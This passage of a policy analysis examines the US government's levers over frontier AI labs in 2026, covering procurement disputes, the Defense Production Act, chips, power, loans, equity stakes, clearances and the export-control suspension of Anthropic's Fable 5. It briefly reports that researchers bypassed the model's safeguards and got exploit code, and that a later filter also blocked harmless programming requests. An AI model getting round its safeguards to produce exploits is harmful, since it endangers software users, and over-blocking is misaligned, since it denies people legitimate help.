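Within hours of the Pentagon's break with Anthropic, OpenAI announced its agreement to supply the Pentagon's classified network. In July it published principles describing its existing military contracts. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Pentagon Hand Caroline Zier Now Leads OpenAI's Limits on Military Artificial Intelligence* (2026), the principles prohibit mass domestic surveillance, the use of OpenAI's technology to direct autonomous weapons, and "high-stakes automated decisions." On paper, the first two are the same limits for which the Pentagon had punished Anthropic.

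The contract wording might explain the difference. A ban on surveillance that is already illegal, for instance, would still let the department do any surveillance the law permits. In an internal memo that leaked in March, Amodei called OpenAI's safeguards mostly "safety theater", but he had just lost the business to OpenAI. Lin's finding suggests another explanation, that officials were punishing Anthropic for arguing with them in public and could have accepted similar limits from a company that did not. OpenAI's principles are its own description of contracts it had already signed, so they can't show which explanation is right.

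xAI had agreed to put its Grok models on the Pentagon's classified systems by about February 23, days before the break with Anthropic, as Axios reported at the time. Google signed later and has not discussed its terms. Hegseth had told Amodei that other suppliers had never raised Anthropic's concerns, and his January order required "any lawful use" language in all AI contracts. If officials followed that order, xAI and Google accepted the condition that Anthropic had rejected. By June the Pentagon was testing models from all three companies as replacements for Claude, according to Tech Times' *The Pentagon Is Racing to Replace Anthropic's Claude* (2026).

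These deals made it easier for the Pentagon to punish Anthropic. The labs never formed the kind of coalition that Emerson described, although some employees wanted something closer to one. A group of OpenAI and Google employees filed a brief in their personal capacities supporting Anthropic, but their employers kept working with the Pentagon.

### Did commercial income protect Anthropic?

Anthropic could afford to lose the government as a customer. Amodei could offer to help the Pentagon leave because the contract was a tiny part of the company's business. Lockheed's managers could not have made the same offer in 1962. Anthropic also had enough money to pursue two lawsuits for months.

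Anthropic's income doesn't explain why it wanted to refuse the Pentagon's terms. Google is far richer and signed an agreement. Anthropic told the court that removing the limits would "erode the very purpose" for which its founders had started the company. Its commercial revenue meant it could afford to act on that belief.

The dispute also showed that the government's share of Anthropic's revenue understates the Pentagon's leverage. The Pentagon buys little from Anthropic but a great deal from companies that use, sell and host Claude, so officials can put pressure on Anthropic through them. A contractor that earns $5 billion a year from the military and pays Anthropic $20 million would not risk its military revenue to keep a product it could replace. Hegseth's boycott had no legal basis, but it frightened customers within days.

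This pressure did not make Anthropic give in. One reason may be that giving in might not have spared it punishment. Lin read one of the government's filings as a concession that Anthropic could not have escaped punishment just by accepting the terms on February 27, since the department claimed to fear secret changes to Claude whatever the contract allowed. But Michael's email of March 4 suggests otherwise, and Lin thought officials might have made a quiet deal once they had punished Anthropic in public.

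The punishment may have had more effect on other companies. Lin concluded that officials wanted to make an example of Anthropic, and the trade associations said their members feared similar treatment. This effect is hard to find in the labs' contracts. xAI made its deal a few days before the order, and OpenAI reached its deal on the day of the order, too soon for the consequences to have influenced it much. Google signed later, but it had been negotiating before the order and might have accepted the terms anyway.

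Commercial income therefore protected Anthropic from the loss of government contracts, though much of that income depended on the courts' protection. In Pfeffer and Salancik's terms, Lin's rulings reduced the government's discretion over a resource Anthropic needed, its access to private customers. If she had refused the injunction, Amazon and Google would have had to decide whether to risk their Pentagon business by continuing to sell Claude, and Anthropic's revenue might have been much lower by May.

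The D.C. Circuit's decision restores some of that discretion. If the full court lets it stand, the Pentagon will be able to legally exclude a lab from its contractors' military work for training its model to refuse certain tasks. How much the lab loses will depend on how much it sells to those contractors, so even a company that sells nothing directly to the government could lose a great deal.

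## Chips, electricity and public capital as sources of dependence

The fourth premise of the sceptical argument is that nothing else the government holds can create the dependence that its money did during the Cold War. Besides customers, frontier labs need chips, data centers, electricity, and capital to pay for all three. The federal government owns very little of any of these, but it has legal powers over the companies that do. Its strongest power is over chips that those companies have already installed.

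### Who owns the computing power

A lab without chips can't train new models or run the ones it has, so losing access to chips would do far more harm than losing any one customer. Google and xAI use data centers that they or their parent companies own. OpenAI and Anthropic rent most of their computing capacity from companies such as Microsoft, Amazon, Google and Oracle. Anthropic also rents from SpaceX.

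Few of these chips belong to the government. In 2025 the Energy Department's three fastest supercomputers (El Capitan, Frontier and Aurora) together had about 146,000 processors suitable for AI, while xAI had about 200,000 at its Memphis site alone. The processors differ in speed, so these counts are only a rough comparison. The department also needs its machines for other work, such as simulating nuclear weapons on El Capitan.

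Officials are now asking the labs for computing power. OpenAI, Anthropic and the chip company AMD are putting more than $1 billion into the Genesis Mission, a federal program that applies AI to scientific research, according to a Russian news report, *OpenAI, Anthropic и AMD вложат более $1 млрд в научную программу Трампа* (2026). The federal budget is expected to add $100 million. The administration is cutting research budgets and wants the owners of chips and data centers to carry most of the cost. Researchers will get access through the National Compute platform, which uses both commercial clouds and laboratory machines. The goal is to pool 2 gigawatts of computing capacity by 2030, and 750 megawatts have been reserved so far.

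During the Cold War, the government owned much of the production facilities that aircraft companies used, so an official who wanted to hurt Lockheed could, in principle, take back a factory. OpenAI and Anthropic also depend on facilities they don't own, but those facilities belong to private companies.

Cloud companies have their own reasons to cooperate with officials. The Cairo Review suggests that they may become "quasi-regulators" of AI, citing the example of Fable 5, an Anthropic model that the government temporarily restricted in 2026. Press reports suggested that Amazon's cloud business had alerted officials to a possible way around the model's safeguards. At the time, Anthropic depended on Amazon to host its models and sell them to Amazon's customers.

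Chip suppliers are open to political pressure too. Jensen Huang resigned as chief executive of Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, during a scandal on November 12, 2026. On November 17 the board said it did not intend to bring him back. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that the board had reinstated him by November 23, after President Trump and Vice President Vance pressed the directors. Nvidia also needs the administration's permission to export its best chips. But the company had lost roughly $1 trillion in market value after Huang left, so the directors had a reason to reinstate him apart from the political pressure. Reinstating an executive is also a much smaller favor than refusing chips to a paying customer.

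The labs have some alternatives. Google and Amazon design their own AI chips, AMD competes with Nvidia, and a lab can spread its work across several clouds. These options offer limited help over a few months, because most of the capacity is already taken and one Taiwanese company, TSMC, manufactures nearly all the leading designs. A lab that lost a tenth of its chips could probably replace them within a year, but it might miss a generation of models while it waited.

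### How the Defense Production Act works

The best-known part of the Defense Production Act lets officials move defense orders to the front of the line. The Pentagon uses it on hundreds of thousands of orders a year, mostly without argument. A priority order works as follows:

1. An official decides that a contract serves the national defense and gives it a rating. There are two ratings, DO and the more urgent DX.
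2. A supplier that sells the product or service must normally accept the order and fill it before any unrated order. A DX order also goes ahead of a DO order.
3. The supplier puts the same rating on whatever it has to buy for the job, so the priority passes down the chain to its own suppliers.
4. The government pays for what it gets. The Act protects the supplier from damages if other customers sue over the delay. Anyone who willfully disobeys risks a fine of up to $10,000, a year in prison, or both.

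The Act covers services as well as goods, so officials could apply it to rented computing. Suppose a cloud company has 100,000 chips, with 60,000 rented to a lab and 40,000 to other customers, and the Pentagon places a rated order for 50,000. The lab would lose between 10,000 and 50,000 chips, depending on how many the company took from its other customers. The lab itself would receive no order, and it would have little chance of recovering damages from the cloud company.

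This power is expensive to use on a large scale because the government has to pay for the chips and have a defense use for them. If the Pentagon took over the capacity that Anthropic rents from SpaceX at the same price of $15 billion a year, its annual spending on that capacity would be 75 times the ceiling of its 2025 agreement with Anthropic.

Allocation avoids much of this cost. Under the same part of the Act, the president can control how companies distribute materials, services and facilities. Officials can tell a company to hold capacity in reserve, order it to take or stop a particular action, or limit how much any user may have. In theory, the president could use allocation to cap the computing capacity each lab receives without buying any of it.

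The legal test is harder to meet, though. To control the general distribution of a material in the civilian market, the president must find that it is scarce, critical and essential to defense, and that the government can't otherwise meet its defense needs without causing serious hardship in that market. Presidents have rarely used allocation since the 1950s, but the Federal Emergency Management Agency used it in 2020 to restrict exports of masks and gloves during the coronavirus pandemic.

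Another part of the Defense Production Act provides money, and in October 2026 Trump announced that he would use it to spend $150 million on raising gasoline and diesel production. According to Akin's *Presidential Determination Pursuant To Section 303 Of The Defense Production Act* (2026), the president waived some statutory requirements and let the secretary of war make purchases and commitments and provide other financial support for oil projects. Experts interviewed in CBS News' *Trump to use the Defense Production Act to boost U.S. gas* expected little effect on prices because refineries had no spare capacity and bringing idle units back takes months.

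Chips have the same limitation. jhallard thinks officials could shift existing computing capacity from one lab to another within weeks if the second lab could get it running, whereas chip orders take months or years. The Act is therefore better suited to taking capacity away from a lab than to creating more for a favored one.

The gasoline case also suggests that a president could easily call AI a defense matter. In *The Defense Production Act*, a critique for the libertarian Cato Institute, Grabow (2026) complains that presidents of both parties have used the Act to subsidize favored industries under an "ever-expanding definition of national defense." If that definition can include the price of fuel, it can also include software that the military uses on its classified networks.

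### Reporting and expiry

The Act also lets the president collect information from companies. President Biden used this power in his October 2023 executive order on AI, which required developers to tell the government about any model trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> calculations, including the results of safety tests and the steps they were taking to protect the model from theft. Anyone with a very large computing cluster had to report its location and computing power. In September 2024 the Commerce Department proposed a rule that would have made these reports quarterly.

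Trump revoked the order in January 2025, before the department had finished the rule. The requirement no longer has any force, and no court decided whether a law about industrial production could support it. The Cairo Review still considers the requirement important because it treated powerful models and large computing clusters as things the state was entitled to know about. A later president could try again under the same statute, as long as Congress keeps it in force.

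Most of the Act is temporary. The Senate Appropriations Committee's *Division B—Authorizing Extensions* (2026), a draft from early August, proposed moving the Act's expiry date from September 30 to December 11, 2026. Trump signed the finished bill on September 2, according to the White House's *Congressional Bill H.R. 6500 Signed into Law* (2026). The Trucker's *Surface transportation among projects funded by new CR signed by Trump* (2026) lists defense production among the authorities the bill extended.

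Government funding runs out on the same day. The Legal 500's *Beyond The Midterms* (2026) predicts that Congress will pass either a large year-end package or another short extension, perhaps into January or March 2027. Congress has usually renewed the Act, but officials can't threaten a lab very convincingly with a law that may lapse within weeks.

If the Act lapsed, the president would still have a narrower power under the military draft law, which allows compulsory orders for articles or materials that Congress has authorized for the armed forces. If a company refuses such an order, the government can take over its plant. A court would have to decide whether an AI model or an hour of rented computing counts as an article or a material.

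### Could officials demand a model?

The Pentagon threatened to use the Act against Anthropic in February 2026, then turned to procurement law instead. Whether the threat would have worked depends on what officials asked for.

Their case would be strongest if they ordered a model the lab already sells, on its existing terms. This would be close to an ordinary priority order, and the lab would only have to serve the military before other customers.

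An order for the same model without the lab's usage restrictions would be harder to defend. Under the Commerce Department's rules, a supplier may reject a rated order if the buyer won't meet the supplier's regular terms of sale. A lab could argue that its ban on certain uses is one of those terms. Officials could answer that a seller can't use its contract to cancel a power that Congress gave the president. Anthropic wrote special terms for military users and changed them several times in negotiation, which would make it harder to show what its regular terms were.

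The weakest case would be an order to retrain a model to stop refusing certain tasks. The rules also let a supplier reject an order for something it doesn't supply, and the retrained model wouldn't exist yet. jhallard notes that it is unclear whether the Act can compel a company to make a new product, even one as well defined as a mask or a ventilator. Officials could not fully specify the model they wanted, because researchers don't understand exactly how a model's refusals are connected to its other abilities. A company might also object that the government was forcing it to express something, which would raise a First Amendment question.

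Even a successful order might give the Pentagon less than it wanted. In jhallard's imagined version of the dispute, the military obtains a copy of an existing model on its own terms. Better commercial models are available within three months, and within a year hobbyists may be running something comparable on their own machines. The military would have to keep demanding new copies, and each demand would give the lab another chance to go to court. A priority order for missiles doesn't have this problem, since a missile delivered this year will still be useful in five years.

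### Chip tariffs

Most advanced AI chips come from abroad, so a tariff can raise every lab's costs at once. In January 2026 Trump imposed a 25% tariff on certain advanced chips under section 232 of a 1962 trade law, which allows tariffs that protect national security. He exempted chips bound for U.S. data centers, so the tariff had little effect on the labs' costs at first.

The exemption could matter more than the tariff. Losing the exemption would cost $2.5 billion on $10 billion of imported chips. The importer would pay first, and a lab that rents its chips would probably pay more for cloud services later. The president can act quickly under this law, and courts have generally accepted broad use of it. But a tariff on all chips equally would hurt cooperative labs as much as defiant ones. To pressure a single lab, officials would have to decide exemptions company by company, and refusing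 one after a public argument would look like the retaliation that Judge Lin found in Anthropic's case.

### Electricity and land

A data center that draws one gigawatt uses about as much electricity as 800,000 American homes. Labs need power almost as badly as they need chips, but state and local governments hold much of the authority over it. Under the Federal Power Act, a federal commission regulates interstate transmission and wholesale sales, while states oversee local distribution, retail prices and most decisions about where to build power plants. Counties and cities usually decide whether to allow a data center.

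Local officials have already made decisions that mattered to a frontier lab. When xAI couldn't get enough power from the grid in Memphis, it brought in gas turbines. In July 2025 the Shelby County Health Department, applying a federal clean-air law, gave xAI a permit to run 15 of them.

Texas has even more control because most of the state is on its own power grid, which is largely outside the federal commission's jurisdiction. A 2025 state law requires new large data centers to have equipment that lets the grid operator cut their power in an emergency, but the law does not help the Pentagon win contract disputes.

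States may soon use these powers more. More than half of voters in an NBC exit poll said AI and data centers had heavily influenced their choice of candidates in the November 2026 elections, according to Lau and colleagues. Democrats gained six governorships, for a total of 30, and many of the candidates had promised to act on data centers. Lau and colleagues think states may move faster than Congress, whose unfinished business for December includes a bill to speed up permits, according to The Legal 500.

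The federal government controls its own land more firmly. In July 2025 Trump ordered agencies to speed up permits for large data centers and open federal sites to them. The Energy Department then chose four of its properties: Idaho National Laboratory, Oak Ridge in Tennessee, Paducah in Kentucky and Savannah River in South Carolina. All four had housed nuclear work, so they had space and security, and some had strong power connections.

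A lab that can build on private land doesn't need one of these sites. But if it puts a $10 billion data center on land leased from the Energy Department, it can't move the building, and the department may have a say over expansion, new power lines and who can enter. This would resemble the Cold War arrangement in which companies built aircraft in government-owned plants, except that the lab would have paid for the data center.

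State restrictions on data centers could push labs toward federal sites, where developers may avoid some local land-use rules. Each state that turns data centers away makes those sites more valuable, so governors who want to slow the industry could end up increasing the federal government's influence over it.

### The argument over a backstop

The labs' need for outside capital could also make them dependent on the government. On November 5, 2025, Sarah Friar, OpenAI's chief financial officer, suggested that a federal guarantee could help finance the company's chips and data centers, using the word "backstop." Under a loan guarantee, the government promises to repay lenders if the borrower can't. Friar withdrew the remark within hours, saying the word had confused her point that government and industry both had a part to play.

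David Sacks, then the White House adviser on AI, answered the next day that there would be no federal bailout for the industry. He argued that the country had at least five major frontier companies, so others would take the place of any that failed. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company neither had nor wanted guarantees for its data centers, though he thought they might be appropriate for chip factories. In a letter the month before, OpenAI had asked the White House to extend a tax credit for chip manufacturing to AI data centers and servers.

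A government loan guarantee might tempt a lab by lowering its interest costs. Suppose a lab wants to borrow $20 billion, and lenders ask for 9% interest without a guarantee and 5% with one. The guarantee would save the lab $800 million a year, four times the ceiling of a 2025 Pentagon award, and would cost the government no cash unless the lab failed to repay. In exchange, officials could set conditions for as long as the loan lasted. In 1971 Congress rescued Lockheed this way, guaranteeing up to $250 million in bank loans while the company struggled to finish a civilian airliner.

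jhallard describes how a dispute with the government could bring a lab to that point. Investors grow nervous about political risk, the lab struggles to raise money and its commitments to buy computing start to look dangerous. The government can't let it fail, because the cloud companies are relying on those payments, so it guarantees the debts. In return it asks for seats on the board, regular reports and more classified work.

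The first steps in this sequence have not happened to Anthropic, as its record stock market offering showed. A lab with OpenAI's losses would be more vulnerable if investors lost confidence. Even then, Sacks's reasoning suggests that officials might let one lab fail if its rivals could take over its customers and chips.

Some federal credit already reaches the industry through its suppliers. In November 2025 the Energy Department lent Constellation, a power company, $1 billion to restart a nuclear reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania. Microsoft has agreed to buy the electricity. The loan makes Constellation answerable to the department, but it gives officials no direct leverage over Microsoft or the labs that rent Microsoft's computers.

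### Shares in place of contracts

The government has become a shareholder in many companies since 2025. Mint's *See the Trump administration stock portfolio that spans more than 40 companies* counts 43 deals for shares, or for warrants that it may later exchange for shares, costing around $30 billion in total. Fourteen of them involve semiconductors. Many of the deals also include loans or supply agreements, often with special structures whose legal authority analysts say is untested.

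The largest chip deal is with Intel. In August 2025 the government took about 9.9% of the company for $8.9 billion. Most of that money came from grants that officials had already awarded to Intel but not yet paid. Two weeks earlier Trump had publicly called on Intel's chief executive to resign. The government received no seat on the board and agreed to vote with the directors on most matters. Its influence over Intel came mainly from the unpaid grants and the president's attacks, both of which predated the stake.

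A similar deal with a frontier lab would be much larger. CoinGape's *Donald Trump Says US Government Might Take Stakes in OpenAI and Anthropic* reports that OpenAI was seeking a valuation of $1.4 trillion. At that valuation, a 9.9% stake would cost about $139 billion, more than four times what the government has spent on all 43 deals.

OpenAI has discussed giving away shares, which would go to a proposed "Public Wealth Fund," according to Tech Times' *Trump Says The US Government May Take Equity Stakes In OpenAI* (2026). Trump said in June that the government might take stakes in OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, and when TIME asked him again in the fall, he said only, "I might." Reports in July put OpenAI's possible contribution at 5%, which would be worth $70 billion at the valuation the company later sought. A person familiar with the matter told Reuters that Anthropic had held no such talks.

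A donated stake would bring OpenAI no money, so it would not create financial dependence, though the company might expect help with permits or friendlier regulators in return. The stake could also make officials more reluctant to harm the company. The government's Intel shares were worth as much as $61 billion before a sell-off cut them to roughly $41 billion, and anyone who harms Intel now also reduces the value of public property. If the public owned $70 billion of OpenAI's shares, a president who declared the company a danger to national security would risk the same kind of loss.

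### How the levers compare

The ratings below are judgments about the position in late 2026.

| Lever | Speed | Legal footing | Labs it reaches |
|---|---|---|---|
| Priority order for existing chips or cloud capacity | Weeks | Strong for a real defense need, but expires December 11 unless renewed | All, mostly through suppliers |
| Allocation of computing capacity | Weeks to months | Possible in the statute, rarely used | All |
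| Order to retrain a model | Months, with a lawsuit likely | Weak | One at a time |
| Chip tariffs | Days to weeks | Strong for a general tariff, weaker for targeted exemptions | All that use imported chips |
| Federal land | Years | Strong | Only those that lease a site |
| Grid connections and local permits | Months to years | Mainly state and local | Those building in that state |
| Loans and guarantees | Months | Depends on an existing program or a new law | Those short of capital |
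| Shares | Months | Untested in many recent deals | Those willing to negotiate |
| Private pressure on suppliers | Days | None needed for a request, none available for an order | Potentially all |

Priority orders and allocation come closest to replacing the Pentagon's old power as a customer. Computing power is critical to every lab, alternatives are scarce in the short run, and the president has some legal discretion over who gets it. That discretion is narrower than it may appear from the table, because officials must show a defense purpose. If a priority order took a lab's chips just after a quarrel with the government, the lab could also call the order retaliation, as Anthropic did with the Pentagon's measures.

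Government income also influenced Lockheed differently from any of these powers. The company had to win new orders every few years, so its managers had reason to consider the customer's wishes even when nobody had threatened them. A priority order, by contrast, is a single event that a lab can fight in court. No frontier lab has publicly accepted both federal land for its data centers and a federal guarantee on its debts. A lab that did would be the closest present-day equivalent to Lockheed, since it would have to keep returning to the same officials for permission and credit.

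## Security clearances and export licences

A frontier lab can change chip suppliers or build in another state, but only the federal government can grant its staff security clearances or license its exports. Export licensing has given the government more leverage than clearances have. In June 2026, an export order from the Commerce Department led Anthropic to withdraw its two newest models worldwide within hours, although the company had resisted the Pentagon since February.

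### Getting and losing a clearance

A personnel clearance is the government's decision that a person may see classified information up to a certain level. A facility clearance is the same kind of decision about a company. The Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency runs the process for the Pentagon and many other agencies, and a company usually goes through it as follows:

1. An agency, or a contractor that already has a clearance, sponsors the company for work that involves secrets. A company can't apply on its own.
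2. The company signs a security agreement and discloses its owners, directors, debts and foreign income.
3. Its top manager and security officers get personnel clearances.
4. Officials look for foreign ownership, control or influence, and the company has to limit whatever they find.
5. Once the company has its clearance, it sponsors the employees who need access. They describe their finances, travel and foreign contacts on a long form, which investigators check. Normally only American citizens qualify.

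The labs have investors and customers worldwide, which complicates the check for foreign influence. SoftBank, a Japanese company, is one of OpenAI's largest shareholders. The disclosure form also asks whether a company gets at least 5% of its revenue from one foreign customer, or at least 30% from all foreign customers combined. Answering yes doesn't disqualify a company. If a foreign investor has a small stake and can't choose a director, a board resolution denying the investor access to classified information may be enough. If a foreign owner controls the company, the owner may have to hand its voting rights to US citizens with security clearances.

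An employee who leaves classified work loses access to classified information, and a company with no classified contracts eventually loses its facility clearance. Officials can also suspend a person's access immediately, though they normally give reasons and allow an appeal before revoking it. A company that does nothing about new foreign influence can become ineligible for new classified contracts. In 1988 the Supreme Court held that judges should generally leave clearance decisions to the executive branch. Courts can still hear claims that officials acted for an unconstitutional reason, such as retaliation, but a lab would probably find a clearance decision harder to reverse than a procurement decision.

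Cleared staff also need an accredited network to work on. Engineers document how the system works, assessors test it, and a senior official accepts the remaining risk by signing an authorization to operate, which can later be withdrawn. A lab can supply its model to a company that already has a classified network instead of building its own. Claude became available on secret systems in 2024 through Palantir, a software contractor whose accredited platform ran on Amazon's cloud. This saves a lab time, but the lab then depends on its host's permissions as well as its own.

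### What a lab would lose without clearances

The most obvious loss is classified sales, which can be only a tiny part of Anthropic's business.

A lab would also lose some threat intelligence. Cleared employees can hear what spy agencies know about foreign attempts to steal a model's weights, the billions of numbers that let anyone with enough computing power run a copy. That information is hard to replace, because a private security firm sees attacks on its clients but can't read a foreign agency's messages. But much of the government's help doesn't require clearances. Agencies publish unclassified security advice, and government researchers can test a lab's safeguards without sharing secrets.

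The experience of SentinelOne, a cybersecurity company, suggests that clearances matter little to a firm with mostly private customers. In April 2025 President Trump ordered officials to suspend its employees' clearances because the company employed Chris Krebs, a former official who had rejected Trump's claims about the 2020 election. SentinelOne said that fewer than ten employees had clearances and that it expected no material effect on its business. Krebs resigned a week later. He said the decision was his alone, but the order may have contributed to it, an effect that would not appear in the company's sales.

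Threatening to withhold clearances gives the government leverage over a lab only to the extent that the lab wants classified work or secret information. That would change if Congress made clearances a condition of training the most capable models. The Atomic Energy Act already treats information about nuclear weapons design as secret from the moment anyone creates it, even without government money, and restricts it to cleared people. If a similar law covered frontier AI, a lab could no longer avoid the requirement by giving up government contracts. Bell Labs' managers feared something similar in 1948, that the military would classify the transistor.

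### What export law controls

The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) enforces the Export Administration Regulations, which cover commercial goods, software and technology that could also have military uses. Since October 2022, the regulations have restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China.

The regulations also apply inside the United States. If a company shows controlled technology to a foreign national in California, the law treats this as a "deemed export" to that person's home country. The rule covers engineers on temporary work visas but not permanent residents.

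BIS can add a restriction without writing a public rule by sending a company an "is informed" letter, which immediately requires it to get a license for a particular export. BIS had used such letters fairly regularly to stop chip sales to China, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive* (2026). A willful violation of export law can bring 20 years in prison and a $1 million fine, far heavier penalties than under the Defense Production Act.

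### From the diffusion rule to the rule on remote access

In January 2025, in the last days of the Biden administration, BIS issued the AI Diffusion Rule. It sorted countries into tiers. Close allies could buy American AI chips fairly freely, most other countries faced limits on quantity, and countries under an arms embargo could get almost none. The rule also required licenses for exporting the weights of the most powerful models, unless the developer had published them.

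BIS announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule, after industry and allied governments protested. It did not formally rescind the rule until November 19, 2026, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). For those 18 months, companies were unsure which parts of the rule still mattered, because some parts repeated older guidance.

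Meanwhile the administration began tying chip export licenses to payments, and in August 2025 Nvidia and AMD agreed to give the government 15% of their revenue from certain chips sold to China. The legal basis was doubtful, because the Constitution forbids taxes on exports and the export statute forbids fees for license applications. Later that month Nvidia told investors that officials had not published a rule to put the payments into effect.

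In December 2025 Trump said he would allow sales of a faster Nvidia chip, the H200, to approved Chinese customers in return for a 25% share of the sales. In January, BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) allowed case-by-case approval. The 25% chip tariff that Trump imposed that month let the government collect its share when chips passed through the United States on their way to China.

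The rule that BIS issued in November 2026 deals with companies that rent American chips instead of buying them. The Treasury Department and the National Security Council directed and wrote it, according to BIS (2026), an unusual arrangement for an export rule. Its main parts are:

- **Remote access.** Suppliers need a license to send advanced chips to any data center in the world that they know will provide a large amount of computing to companies with headquarters or parent companies in China, Macau or other countries under an American arms embargo. The limit equals the full power of about 750 Nvidia H100 chips, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026).
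- **Five more countries.** Advanced chips need a license to go to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil. Recipients with American headquarters are exempt but must report monthly, as Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) explains.
- **The United Arab Emirates.** Chips going there need a license unless the transaction involves only entities that the government has already approved.
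- **Model weights.** BIS removed the diffusion rule's control on exporting weights.

The most important detail for a lab may be in the rule's introduction. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) notes that the limit also counts computing that a data center provides to a customer from another country if that customer supplies AI models to a Chinese company. An American lab that rents servers in Japan and supplies models to a Chinese-owned firm could therefore create a licensing problem for the data center. If the data center won't say who its customers are, the law presumes that the chip supplier knows about the forbidden use.

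Chips already abroad can also require new permission. If a foreign data center starts serving restricted companies above the limit, its operator must get authorization, according to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026). Operators that were already doing this have 90 days to obtain a license. Commerce can add countries to the list of five, so a lab planning a foreign data center has to account for possible rule changes during construction.

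### The suspension of Claude Fable 5

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on June 9, 2026. They share one underlying model, but Fable 5 had strong safeguards for general use, while only a small group of partners received Mythos 5 to help them defend software. On June 12, the government ordered Anthropic to suspend access to both models for every foreign national inside or outside the United States, including the company's own foreign employees, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026). Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality as people logged in, so it cut off everyone.

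Anthropic's suspension resulted from a federal order that restricted foreign access to a model already on the market. The order did not require Anthropic to cut off Americans. A U.S. official confirmed that the Commerce Department had issued it, and Bloomberg published the letter on June 16. National Law Review's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) calls it the first known use of export controls on a particular frontier model for national security reasons.

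The controls on Fable 5 lasted 18 days. On June 26, Commerce again allowed a list of organizations to use Mythos 5, including their foreign employees, and also allowed Anthropic's foreign employees to use it, according to Tech Policy Press' *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos But Major Questions Remain*. Commerce lifted the controls on both models on June 30, and Anthropic restored access to Fable 5 the next day.

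The order followed a report by Amazon researchers, who had found a way around some of Fable 5's safeguards and used the model to identify flaws in software. In one case, the model also wrote code showing how to exploit a flaw. David Sacks, by then a former White House adviser on AI, said officials had asked Anthropic to fix the problem or withdraw the model, but the company had refused. He described the result as the "operability of a cyber weapon." Lawrence (2026) reported in *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* that a senior official blamed the company's "recklessness."

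Anthropic called the bypass narrow and the flaws minor. Its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that every model the company tested, including much weaker ones, could write the same exploit. If so, keeping Fable 5 offline did little to protect anyone from that technique. Anthropic ran the tests itself, but government researchers also examined the safeguards and, according to the company, found them extraordinarily strong.

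Before access returned, Anthropic trained a new filter that blocked the reported technique in more than 99% of cases but also blocked a larger number of harmless programming requests. Anthropic promised the government earlier access to important new models, staff to work beside official testers, and a "significant compute allocation" for government research. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said his department had worked with the company to "analyze and approve Fable 5," although no law had required approval before the release.

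The order probably secured at least some of these promises, but Anthropic had already cooperated with government testers for nearly two years. Earlier in June, Amodei had argued that the government should be able to block dangerous models after an outside assessment. Anthropic found Commerce's requests for stronger safeguards and closer testing much easier to accept than the Pentagon's request that it give up limits it considered part of its purpose.

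Refusing the Pentagon's terms in February had put Anthropic's sales at risk, but disobeying the order would have exposed its managers to criminal prosecution. Anthropic could comply without lasting damage to its business because Fable 5 had been available for only three days and the company's other models stayed online. Its revenue kept growing that summer. Complying would have been much harder if the order had lasted longer and covered older models.

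OpenAI also came under pressure that month. *White House lifts export control on Anthropic* (Gold, 2026) reports that the White House asked OpenAI to limit its next model, GPT-5.6, to a small number of government-approved partners. OpenAI said it didn't believe such a process should become the long-term default. Officials had just shown that they could stop a model within hours, so the request was probably harder to refuse than it would have been in May.

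### Is using a model an export?

Export law clearly covers some of what a lab does. If Anthropic sent Fable 5's weights to a data center in Germany, that would be an export, and BIS could try to require a license by letter even without a standing rule on weights. But ordinary users send prompts to Anthropic's servers and receive answers, never the weights.

Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* argues that this exchange is probably not a "release" of technology, which the deemed-export rule requires. BIS wrote in 2016 that potential access to technology doesn't count if it reveals nothing about how the technology works, and it has treated cloud computing as a service outside the regulations. Commerce could answer that a rival can ask a model huge numbers of questions and train its own model on the replies, which is called distillation. But a skilled programmer can sometimes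 reconstruct source code from a finished program, and the deemed-export rule still excludes finished programs.

Commerce also chose an odd rule. Its letter cited a regulation on military intelligence users in countries including China, Russia and Venezuela, but applied the restriction to people from every country, including, for example, a German nurse using Fable 5 in Chicago.

In *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, Rozenshtein (2026) thinks the government had a plausible argument about some of the model's answers. The regulations define technology to include information necessary to develop or use controlled items, and a working plan for a cyberattack might qualify. Harmless answers would not, so this argument supports a ban on all foreign access only if Anthropic's filters can't separate them from the controlled ones. He also points out that the House passed a bill in January 2026 to extend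 export law to remote access, which suggests that existing law didn't already cover it.

No court ruled on the order before Commerce lifted it. A customer, Legion Legaltech, sued on June 23, but Anthropic negotiated instead. A lawsuit would have been difficult because Congress exempted export decisions from the statute that companies normally use to challenge federal agencies. Anthropic could still have made constitutional claims or argued that Commerce had exceeded its powers. Officials reportedly had no plans to restrict other models with similar abilities, and Hegseth publicly celebrated the order, so the company might have argued that the order was another act of retaliation.

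### One lab's exposure

Suppose a lab has $40 billion in yearly sales, including $16 billion from customers abroad. Its newest model brings in a quarter of its sales in every country. The table shows the most it could lose under four kinds of government order.

| What the lab has to withdraw | Yearly sales affected | Sales affected in 18 days |
|---|---|---|
| Newest model, customers abroad | $4 billion | $0.20 billion |
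| Newest model, everyone | $10 billion | $0.49 billion |
| All models, customers abroad | $16 billion | $0.79 billion |
| All models, everyone | $40 billion | $1.97 billion |

Even the narrowest order would affect as much revenue in 18 days as the ceiling of a 2025 Pentagon award. The actual loss would be smaller if customers switched to one of the lab's older models. If four-fifths of the affected sales shifted to those models, withdrawing the newest model from everyone would cost about $0.1 billion. However, the estimates for customers abroad could be too low because they leave out American companies with foreign employees. A bank in New York, for example, might drop a model that some of its staff could not legally use.

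Officials could also set conditions instead of stopping sales. If they asked for 15% of the lab's foreign revenue, as they did with Nvidia and AMD, the lab would owe $2.4 billion a year.

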